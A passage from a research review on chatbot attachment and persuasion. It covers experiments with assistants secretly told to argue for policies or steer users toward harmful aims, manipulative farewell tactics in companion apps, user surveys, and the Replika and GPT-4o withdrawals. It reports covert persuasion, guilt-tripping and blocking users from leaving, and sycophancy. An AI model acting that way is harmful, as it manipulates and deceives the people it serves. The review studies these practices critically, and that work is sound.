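Correcting for missed exposure doubles the estimate, but only to about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the arguments that did reach people must have been much weaker than those in the open conversation.

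The covert mentions had a smaller effect partly because they were short. When the assistant raised UBI, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. It also made its point in passing, so the user had less chance to object and hear a reply. The effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations gave the assistant an opening to raise UBI within a day of that survey, the covert effect was 0.10 SD, compared with 0.06 SD among those who had such a conversation within a week. But people who had just been discussing money may differ from others in ways that affect how they respond.

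Hearing more arguments didn't clearly make people more persuaded. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would give the assistant to make an argument. The third with the most predicted openings heard an average of 1.87 arguments and were no more persuaded than the third with the fewest, who heard 0.78. Since the groups differed by only about one argument per person, this is weak evidence about what dozens of arguments would do.

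### Users noticed the bias

People in the covert group were more likely to say the assistant was biased (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points). They were also less willing to recommend it (by 0.13 points) or keep using it (by 0.14 points). These differences are small, but the assistant had mentioned UBI only about twice per person.

People's behavior changed less than what they said. People in the covert group trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and sent about four fewer messages each, a difference that was not significant. The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, which may have kept some dissatisfied people from leaving.

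Noticing persuasion didn't make people immune to it either. People in the open conversation were far more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it influenced them much more. The main risk of users noticing persuasion may therefore be that they leave. Attachment could reduce that loss, because users who would miss a chatbot might tolerate a bias that would make others switch to a rival.

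A determined company could also do more than Velez and colleagues, who told the assistant to be restrained and did not train a model specifically to persuade. On the other hand, participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

### Trust, familiarity and attachment

The result most relevant to attachment compares people who already trusted the assistant with those who didn't. The covert arguments moved the first group by 0.060 SD and the second by 0.021 SD. Both groups included people whose assistant did not argue about UBI, so the comparison has all four terms of the interaction formula, with trust in place of a bond. The interaction is 0.060 − 0.021 = 0.039 SD.

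That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09 SD either way, so the arguments might have worked much better on trusting people, or somewhat worse. The researchers also didn't assign trust, so people who trusted the assistant may have differed in other ways, such as how often they talked to it about money.

The experiment offers little reason to think that many participants became attached to the assistant. Average trust in it rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, and even that rise could partly reflect unhappy participants dropping out. Trust also differs from attachment, since someone can trust an assistant and find it useful for a month of holiday planning without missing it afterwards. The published survey questions cover trust, bias and ease of use, but not whether people would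 turn to the assistant for comfort or be sad to lose it.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of familiarity either, because all three groups went through the same four weeks. Measuring that effect would require a group that first used the assistant when the covert arguments began. To study a bond, the researchers could have varied the assistant's warmth, as Kirk and colleagues did in their month-long trial.

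### Trust and reported opinion change in Talk2AI

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), an Italian study of repeated conversations, found a clearer link between trust and influence, but its design makes the link harder to interpret. In spring 2025, 770 adults talked to a language model once a week for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person one of four models and one of three topics: climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their views, and each conversation lasted ten turns.

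The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, keep its replies short and never let the participant change the subject. The instructions did not specify which conclusion to argue for. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep instead of donating to a relevant charity.

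In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found that trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much people said their opinions had changed. A statistical model combining trust with personality, age and other factors explained 34% of the variation in these answers, but only 24% of the variation in the imaginary donations. People's convictions were fairly stable from week to week, and those who began highly convinced rarely became much less so.

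The trust questionnaire makes this result relevant to attachment. One item asks whether people would feel discomfort if their interactions with a language model were suddenly interrupted or blocked, which is close to separation distress. Another asks whether they feel at ease sharing their ideas. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed the questionnaire in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* and found that it measured both "closeness" and "reliance". Talk2AI combined the items into a single score, so its results can't show which of the two mattered. The questions are also about language models in general, not the one a participant had been talking to.

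The larger problem is that people reported their own opinion change. A participant who thinks highly of AI may be more willing to say that a conversation with it influenced them, even if their views did not change. Carrillo and colleagues advise treating these answers as a subjective sense of having been influenced. The study also had no group without a persuasive conversation and did not randomly assign trust. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations, and those who disliked talking to AI may have been more likely to drop out.

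The field experiment avoids the first two problems because it compares people's answers about UBI with those of people whose assistant never argued about it. It is therefore better evidence on whether trust increases influence, though its result is uncertain. Talk2AI's title goes too far in saying that language models can persuade "only" susceptible people. The study's results could mean that trusting people are easier to persuade, or that they are more inclined to credit AI with changing their minds.

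### Would a companion find more openings?

A companion chatbot has a clear advantage over most would-be persuaders because its user is already listening and may write to it every evening. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that being persuasive is the easy part for an AI, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of an American political campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied.

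But the covert assistant had people's attention too, and it mentioned UBI in only 3.4% of conversations. At the same rate, a companion that had five conversations a day with its user would mention it nine or ten times in eight weeks instead of twice. The extra mentions could matter if their effects add up, but the field experiment found no sign that they do.

A companion might also be able to raise a subject unprompted more easily than an assistant can. An assistant can't easily bring up tax policy when someone asks for a pasta recipe. A companion that chats about its invented day could say it has been reading about people who can't pay their rent, and a user who is fond of it might ask to hear more.

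How often a chatbot has a chance to persuade a user also depends on the subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. A user who confides in a companion every day may seldom mention an election, but she may often give the chatbot a chance to influence her by asking whether her sister was being unfair, whether a pain needs a doctor or whether she can afford to move out.

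In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and the UK choose an everyday problem, such as one about money, health or relationships, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some participants' chatbots had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending or emotional reliance on the chatbot, or benign, such as encouraging people to seek support offline.

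Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Chatbots with a hidden aim shifted beliefs toward it by 5.8 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for ordinary chatbots, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Chatbots with harmful aims shifted beliefs by about 10 points, while those with benign aims had no clear effect, perhaps because people already agreed with the benign advice. Giving the chatbot a profile of the user made no significant difference.

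These people had no history with the chatbot, and the researchers measured their beliefs immediately, so the result can't show how much a bond would add. But it suggests that having few openings to persuade people protects their views on public policy much better than their views on their own lives. A companion chatbot could go a year without mentioning UBI but answer a question about the user's sister every week.

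## Surveys, interviews and chat logs

A chatbot can advise people on personal matters only if they bring them up. Surveys suggest that many people do, mostly with general assistants and usually not every day. Surveys and chat logs also show that attached users tend to trust chatbots more and ask them more questions. These findings are correlations, so trusting people may be more likely to become attached in the first place.

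### How many people seek company or support

Before their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how often they used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. A third had done so in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 68% of this third had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Users of companionship products therefore made up less than 2% of the whole sample.

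Two 2026 publications give lower or narrower figures. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025.

| Survey | Group | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
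| Enock and Margetts | UK adults who use chatbots at least weekly | Personal and emotional support | 31% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Companionship, ever | 4% |

Question wording probably explains some of the differences. Kirk's question includes social interaction, and Enock and Margetts count asking for help with important decisions, so someone who asked ChatGPT whether to take a job could say yes. Kirk's participants had also volunteered to spend a month talking to an AI, which may have attracted people who already liked doing so. Pew recruits its panel at random from home addresses, so its figures probably represent the whole population better, at least in the United States.

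Younger people use chatbots this way more often. Pew Research Center found that one in five Americans under 30 gets emotional support from them. In Kirk's sample, heavy AI users had 15.5 times the odds of having sought companionship or support from AI compared with people who had rarely or never used it.

Surveys may miss emotional support that people did not set out to find. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that such support often arises when people use a general assistant for an ordinary task. A student who asks for help with an essay, for example, may end up talking about her fear of failing. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which only 11.8% of people said they used AI for companionship, but 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs. The gap is probably so wide both because the study defined such behaviour broadly and because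 people did not notice or admit it.

None of these figures measures attachment, since a person can ask a chatbot for comfort once and never think of it again. People also take advice from chatbots without looking for comfort. In Pew Research Center's American survey, 20% used them for medical advice, twice as many as for emotional support.

People seem more cautious about a chatbot's advice on relationships than on some other subjects. In Enock and Margetts's survey, between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on subjects such as health, elections and the law, but only 38% did on personal relationships. On most topics, respondents trusted friends and family more than chatbots. These are averages across the public, and people with a strong bond with a chatbot may feel differently.

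### Attachment and asking for information

Zhang and Sreepada (2026), in *Seeking With Sentiment*, surveyed 900 American adults who used generative AI at least twice a week. Respondents rated their emotional bond with AI on four seven-point scales, one of which ran from "no feelings of attachment" to "strong feelings of attachment". They also rated how much they trusted the information AI gave them and how often they used it to look for four kinds of information.

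People who were more attached asked about everything more often, and the difference was largest for personal advice. The table shows the differences after adjusting for trust in AI, knowledge of AI, concern about its risks, and demographics.

| Kind of information | Increase in use for each SD of attachment | Extra variation that attachment explains |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 0.30 SD | 6.4% |
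| Politics | 0.21 SD | 2.9% |
| Health | 0.13 SD | 1.1% |
| Science | 0.09 SD | 0.8% |

The link with personal advice may partly reflect an overlap between the two measures. Someone who talks to a chatbot about her divorce is already treating it somewhat like a confidant, so she would probably feel closer to it than someone who asks about photosynthesis. Most respondents were also not very attached. The average rating was 2.73, well below the midpoint of 4, so the results are better evidence about the difference between slight attachment and none than about people who would grieve for a chatbot.

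Attached people also trusted AI more, by 0.26 SD for each SD of attachment. Zhang and Sreepada propose that attachment raises trust, which then leads people to ask for more information. In their analysis, each extra point of attachment went with 0.37 more points of trust, and each extra point of trust went with 0.44 more points of information-seeking. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through trust:

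0.37 × 0.44 ≈ 0.16

A further 0.20 points did not involve trust. The arithmetic is sound, but the proposed causal order is an assumption. Because the three variables were measured only once, the data would fit the reverse order equally well, in which good answers lead to trust and then to fondness. Zhang and Sreepada acknowledge that information-seeking could lead to attachment, but elsewhere they write that attachment "increased" trust.

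The researchers had expected attachment to be less strongly linked to trust among people who considered AI risky, but they found a stronger link. Each additional point of attachment was associated with 0.42 more points of trust among the more worried respondents and 0.29 among the less worried. The researchers suggest that a bond may override concern about risk. If true, that would be troubling, because warnings would do little for the people who most need them. But good experiences with a chatbot may lead a worried person to both trust and like it, without either feeling causing the other.

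Among people who knew more about AI, attachment was somewhat less strongly linked to trust but more strongly linked to asking chatbots about health or politics.

The survey measured how often people asked for information, not whether they believed the answers or acted on them. Its results therefore fit the idea that a bond gives a chatbot more chances to influence someone, but they can't show that any one answer has more effect on an attached person.

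### People who already have a companion

*Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) surveyed 277 people who already used AI companions, most of them recruited from online Replika communities. These users had far more experience of a companion than the participants in any of the trials. More than half talked to their companion several times a day, and a quarter had used theirs for more than two years.

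The survey measured emotional intimacy with five statements, including that the companion cares deeply for the user and that it would willingly help in any way. Both describe goodwill, so people who agree with them might well give the companion's advice more weight. The survey did not ask whether respondents trusted the companion's information or followed its advice, but researchers could test the link by adding a few questions about this to the same survey.

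Ciriello and colleagues mainly studied who forms the closest bonds. Lonelier users reported slightly more intimacy overall, but this depended on their attachment style, meaning how comfortable and secure they generally feel in close human relationships. Loneliness was associated with more intimacy among insecure users and somewhat less among secure users, although the result for secure users was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Older users reported closer bonds than younger ones, even though younger people are more likely to turn to AI for company.

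In Kirk's trial, participants with poorer social lives found the chatbots slightly less engaging than others did, but wanted more AI companionship in future. The loneliest people may therefore not always be the most attached, or the easiest to influence.

### The withdrawn claim about behaviour and emotion

Surveying the same people twice can help show which of two things changes first. *Behaviour authors emotion*, an essay on a Springer Nature community site, uses this approach with data from 234 university students in Singapore who completed the AI Attachment Scale twice. Researchers developed the scale in five studies with 1,259 people, according to Research@SMU (2026), a Singapore Management University publication. Among other things, the scale measures emotional closeness to AI and social substitution, which means using AI in place of human company.

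The essay used a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each student's closeness in the second survey from both closeness and substitution in the first, and predicts later substitution the same way. Substitution predicted later closeness (coefficient 0.249), but closeness did not significantly predict later substitution. The author concluded that people first rely on AI and then come to feel close to it, and suggested that regulators worried about emotional manipulation might do better to look at habits.

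On 17 August 2026 the author withdrew that conclusion. The surveys had been one week apart, not two to four, and one coefficient had the wrong sign. The author found a more serious problem when reanalysing the answers to individual questions to allow for measurement error.

Measurement error matters because a questionnaire captures closeness only roughly. If the first survey understates how close a student feels to a chatbot, her substitution score may reflect some of the closeness the survey missed, and so predict her later closeness without having caused it. In the new analysis, the coefficient fell to 0.127 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.148). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with both no effect and the original estimate. The author now says that the data don't establish whether substitution or closeness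 comes first.

Even a precise result would have shown only which change tends to come first. Exam pressure, for example, might cause a student both to start studying alone with a chatbot one week and to feel close to it the next. A study of influence would also need to ask in both surveys how much of the chatbot's advice students followed. It could then test whether, among students who started out following the same amount, those who felt closer to the chatbot in the first survey followed more of its advice by the second.

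### What Replika users say about advice

Interviews with Replika users explain why people confide in a companion chatbot, but they provide less evidence about whether people follow its suggestions. For *Beyond Human Bonds*, Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 users, who described Replika as supportive and non-judgemental. Their bonds deepened as they told it more about themselves, and its memory lapses did little to prevent this. Most users did not expect the relationship to be mutual.

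*Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes interviews with another 21 users. They valued the chatbot as a friend that was always available, but said it often simply agreed with them and could become addictive. Frequent agreement makes influence hard to recognise, and interviews can't show whether it occurred, because users can't know what they would have done without the chatbot.

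Some users value the advice itself. In 2020 Vivian Ta and colleagues analysed reviews of Replika and written answers from 66 users, and found that it provided useful information and advice, particularly when people's usual sources of support were unavailable. This suggests that people may sometimes take a companion's advice because they have nobody else to ask, whatever they feel about the chatbot.

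Among the 277 users in Ciriello's study, 35% described their companion as a friend, 26% as a romantic partner and 15% as a counsellor or mentor. People could choose several descriptions, and friends and partners also give advice, so more than 15% may get advice from their companion. Some respondents rejected the idea of a relationship and called their companion a toy or a story generator.

### Whether these bonds count as attachment

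Psychologists use "attachment" more strictly than most people do. In attachment theory, which began with research on infants and their carers, attachment has four markers. Three are seeking someone's company, turning to them for comfort and being distressed at losing them. The fourth is that the attachment figure acts as a secure base, giving the person enough confidence to explore the world independently.

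Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues in a May 2026 working paper that people's relationships with AI companions show all four markers of attachment. The HBS AI Institute summarises the paper in *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. In one study he draws on, 14 Replika users made the companion part of daily routines such as lunch or going to bed. In another, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

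De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, affirm the user and carry little risk of rejection. He also argues that they invite care as well as give it, since a companion that claims to have feelings can make its user feel responsible for them. This sense of responsibility gives the user a reason to comply even if he thinks the companion is wrong. The AI player in pinkgothic's AI-box game relied on a similar feeling of pity.

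A 2026 review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, concluded that people's bonds with them can be meaningful, but that the evidence does not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the reviewers also criticise researchers for confusing attachment with companionship, dependence and the tendency to see machines as human.

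The records of the review's original literature search were lost, so the reviewers had to reconstruct their list of studies, and they don't claim that it is complete. They also included animal-like care robots and older scripted chatbots, and findings about these may not apply well to modern companion chatbots that remember personal details about their users.

The two sides use the same four markers, so they seem to disagree mainly about how much evidence is enough. There is reasonable evidence that some users want to stay close to a chatbot and turn to it for comfort, and some evidence of distress at separation. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those with better relationships with their companion showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The UK AI Security Institute found that during an outage of Character.AI,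 posts on a forum for its users rose to more than 30 times their usual rate of about 33 an hour, and many described anxiety or restlessness. Still, a thousand posts an hour is only one for every 2,500 members of that forum, and some people post angrily when any service goes down.

The secure base is the hardest marker of attachment to establish. Talking to a companion chatbot several times a day doesn't show that the chatbot gives someone the confidence to join a choir or apply for a job. To show that, researchers would need to follow what users do away from the chatbot.

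The cautious view seems right about the field as a whole, because finding one marker in one group of users doesn't show that the same people have all four. But a bond doesn't have to meet the full definition to affect someone's choices. A user who dreads losing a companion may pay to keep it even if it has never served as a secure base. Measuring each marker separately and testing which ones are associated with taking advice would be more useful for research on influence.

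### Emotional use in ChatGPT logs

Chat logs show what people typed or said, which avoids some of the problems with memory and embarrassment. In 2025 Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs that a user was lonely or dependent on the chatbot. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users about their feelings toward ChatGPT. The four-week trial that Fang and colleagues ran was the other half of the same project.

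The great majority of conversations contained no emotional cues. Even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. People in this small group were more likely than others to say they considered ChatGPT a friend. Very heavy users also reported more signs of dependence.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week.

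These figures are compatible with the surveys. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes in 99 conversations and for comfort in one would count among Pew's 10%, but only 1% of her conversations would be emotional. Attached users may also write many messages that show no sign of attachment, and a classifier given only those messages would miss these users.

Neither analysis tracked what people did with ChatGPT's advice. Because emotional use is concentrated among a small share of users, studies that sample users at random could miss its influence. If attachment greatly increased susceptibility in 0.15% of users and had no effect on anyone else, a study of a thousand randomly chosen users would include, on average, only one or two of those affected.

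### Attachment and weakened judgement in Claude conversations

The log analysis most relevant to influence is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might weaken users' judgement. They call this "disempowerment potential" and distinguish three forms: a user might come to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that isn't really his own, or act against his values. For example, Claude might declare a user's partner abusive after hearing one side of an argument, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

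An AI model rated how severe each form was in each conversation. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild forms were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

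The researchers coded attachment as one of four factors that might make disempowerment more likely. Signs of attachment included users treating Claude as a romantic partner or saying they would be lost without it.

| Factor | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, such as a personal crisis | 1 in 300 conversations |
| Attachment to Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance on Claude for everyday tasks or decisions | 1 in 2,500 |
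| Treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

More severe attachment was associated with more severe disempowerment potential, and the same was true of the other three factors. This is some of the best evidence from ordinary use that attachment and influence occur together. Unlike the surveys, it covers how people respond to particular chatbot statements, and it includes people who chose to use Claude for their own reasons.

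This is still a correlation, and vulnerability could explain much of it. A man whose marriage has just ended may become attached to Claude and also ask it to decide what he should do, because he is distressed enough to let anyone decide for him. Both ratings also come from the same transcripts, so a message such as "I'd be lost without you, just tell me what to say to her" could raise a conversation's scores for both attachment and disempowerment, even if the user later ignored Claude's suggestion.

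"Potential" is also an important qualification, because in most cases the researchers could see only that a conversation might weaken someone's judgement. Sometimes users returned and said they had acted on what Claude told them. Some had sent messages it wrote and regretted it, saying they should have listened to their own intuition. But the researchers could not identify from the logs people who acted on advice and never mentioned it again, or those who closed the window and called a friend.

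Users tended to rate conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than other conversations. Their ratings were below average when they appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. But when they appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, their ratings stayed high, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false.

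## Farewell messages, updates and retired chatbots

When contact with a chatbot ends or may end, an attached user may stay a few more minutes, pay, complain or campaign to get the chatbot back. Outsiders can observe these actions, including changes in behaviour that a questionnaire about feelings would miss. Chatbots can delay people who are trying to leave, and users' protests have twice helped to bring a chatbot back. But the delaying tactics work on people with no attachment, and the protesters also had other motives.

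### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of chat logs for phrases such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". These phrases appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% in each of the other two sets. More than half of the longest conversations included one.

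A goodbye shows that a user is about to leave, and companies that earn money from advertising or subscriptions have a reason to delay them. The researchers tested how six apps respond: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the wellness app Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with each chatbot before sending a goodbye from a prepared list. The researchers describe their material as 1,200 real farewells, but only the apps' replies came from real products. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

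| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will want to hear or see | 16% |
| Restraint | Acts as if the user can't go, for example by grabbing his arm | 13% |
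| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

An earlier version of the paper reported that chatbots answered 43% of farewells with one of these tactics. The current figure is 37.4%, or 374 of 1,000 replies from five apps. This excludes Flourish, whose 200 replies contained no manipulation. Including Flourish would lower the figure to 31%. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai.

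If users of companion apps say goodbye about as often as the people in the chat logs, roughly 4 to 9 conversations in 100 would end with a manipulative reply. Someone who has one conversation a day would get such a reply about once every two or three weeks.

The test can't show whether companies intended this behavior. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character whose author wrote him as a jealous boyfriend may grab the user's arm because the role calls for it. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time, does show that a companion app can politely let users leave. Every conversation was new, so the test also can't show how an app treats someone who has used it for a year.

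### Staying after a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults, about 2,300 of whom talked to a chatbot. In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4-based companion called Jessie, then said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

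| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's main result is that engagement after the goodbye rose by up to 14 times. This seems to refer to the number of messages, although the published averages give a ratio of nearly 16. Time rose about sixfold. The ratios are large partly because people hardly respond to a polite farewell. The most effective reply kept people for another 82 seconds. The extra time could be worth money to an app with millions of users, but staying that long is a much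 smaller concession than changing one's mind about a medicine.

Participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and how enjoyable they had expected more conversation to be. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after Jessie hinted at having more to say. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after each of the five replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because an annoyed person replies quickly and leaves. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the effects.

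The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. Three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. After Jessie said she feared being left alone, one person replied, "You take care of yourself too". Others were blunter, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people who were still trying to leave.

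People rated their feelings after the extra conversation, which makes the ratings weaker evidence. A woman who had sent four more messages might conclude that she must have been curious. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives stronger evidence because it compares each feeling across randomly assigned groups. The hint raised average curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and barely changed expected enjoyment.

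Another problem is that the neutral farewell closed the conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" invites a polite reply. An innocent question, such as whether to save a recipe from the chat, might also have kept people talking. The researchers didn't test one, so they can't separate the effect of emotional manipulation from the effect of leaving something unanswered.

### Fifteen minutes without a bond

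The second experiment also varied whether people talked to Jessie for 5 or 15 minutes before the goodbye. It therefore has all four terms of the interaction formula, with a longer conversation standing in for a bond and the hint for the message. The interaction was close to zero for time, messages and words.

This is good evidence that the tactic works without attachment. But we can learn little from it about whether attachment would make the tactic more effective, because 15 minutes is too short for most people to become attached.

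A user's bond with a chatbot might change which tactics work. "I need you" was the least effective reply in the experiment, and a fifth of the people who answered it pushed back. One told Jessie "you're going to stop existing lol". Someone who has confided in a companion every night for two years might feel guilty and stay. De Freitas and colleagues think that guilt may need an established relationship, which would explain why it made no difference here. A company could test this by sending its users either the plea or a neutral farewell at random, then comparing the plea's effect on new and long-term users.

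Manipulative farewells can also drive customers away. In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea and 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. The hint, which had kept people chatting longest, averaged 43, so it didn't seem to put them off, even though they considered it more manipulative than the neutral reply. These people had never used the app, so regular users might object less, as with the transcripts in CompanionSim.

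### Replika users after the 2023 update

An update can take away the companion a user knew while leaving the app in place. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's developer, Luka, responded by removing erotic role play, a paid feature, worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users now answered "let's change the subject". Moderators of Replika communities on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

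For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts from these communities in January and February 2023 to study the reaction. They used software to classify the mood of each post and searched for terms related to refunds and mental health.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
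| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts with mental-health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

Negative posts rose from about 25% of the total to 38%. The researchers found no similar rise in the same period of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of erotic role play very probably caused the increase.

It is harder to tell how much of the reaction was grief. When the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad, 65 expressed sadness outright and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the writer's Replika. Refunds came up five times as often as mental health. Subscribers had paid about $70 a year for a service that had just lost one of its main attractions, but someone who wanted a refund could also have been grieving.

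The posts came from 3,784 people, while Replika had about 2.5 million active users. The rest may not have noticed or minded, or they may have been upset in private.

Other studies in the same paper suggest that losing a companion differs from losing an ordinary product. The researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, the users expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than a favourite app, car or game character, but less than a pet (75). Yet they expected to be no more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing the app or the car. The mourning they predicted therefore seems to be more than annoyance at losing a service, though the study did not measure their reactions to an actual loss.

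In an experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update that made their companion cold and rejecting. Compared with an average mourning score of 8 among people who imagined an update that changed nothing, theirs was 51. The score fell to 39 if the imagined company also let users return to the old version. Some technical improvements upset people too. In a separate experiment, users mourned more when they imagined an update that let their companion talk to thousands of people at once and love hundreds of them.

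On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the update, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their original Replikas, including the erotic role play. Users had complained loudly, and the reversal suggests that they influenced the company. Their Replikas had not asked for help and had been turning them away since the update.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

The same thing happened on a larger scale with an assistant chatbot. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without advance notice, withdrew GPT-4o, which had been the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested on Reddit and on X, where many used the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers would get the model back, and it returned within a week.

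Altman wrote that some people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. In the same post he said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work. A single user could want a model back for both reasons. For example, a novelist who had drafted a book with GPT-4o might miss its company and also need it to finish the last chapter in the same style.

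The launch gave people further reasons to complain. A fault in the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 made it seem less capable on the first day. OpenAI had also removed its older models all at once, so customers who had paid partly for a choice of models lost that choice.

Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*. She found both motives that Altman described, dependence on GPT-4o for work and attachment to it as a companion. She also found that being denied a choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective campaign about users' rights. Because the posts came from people who chose to protest, they can't show how common each motive was among all the model's users.

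Some users may also have missed being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and in Kirk's trial the adjustment that made a chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic. A user who calls the new model cold may partly mean that it disagrees with him more often.

### Retirement in 2026

GPT-4o's return lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners started petitions and filled the live chat of a podcast while Altman was a guest. He replied that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and something to worry about more. OpenAI removed the model on the planned date.

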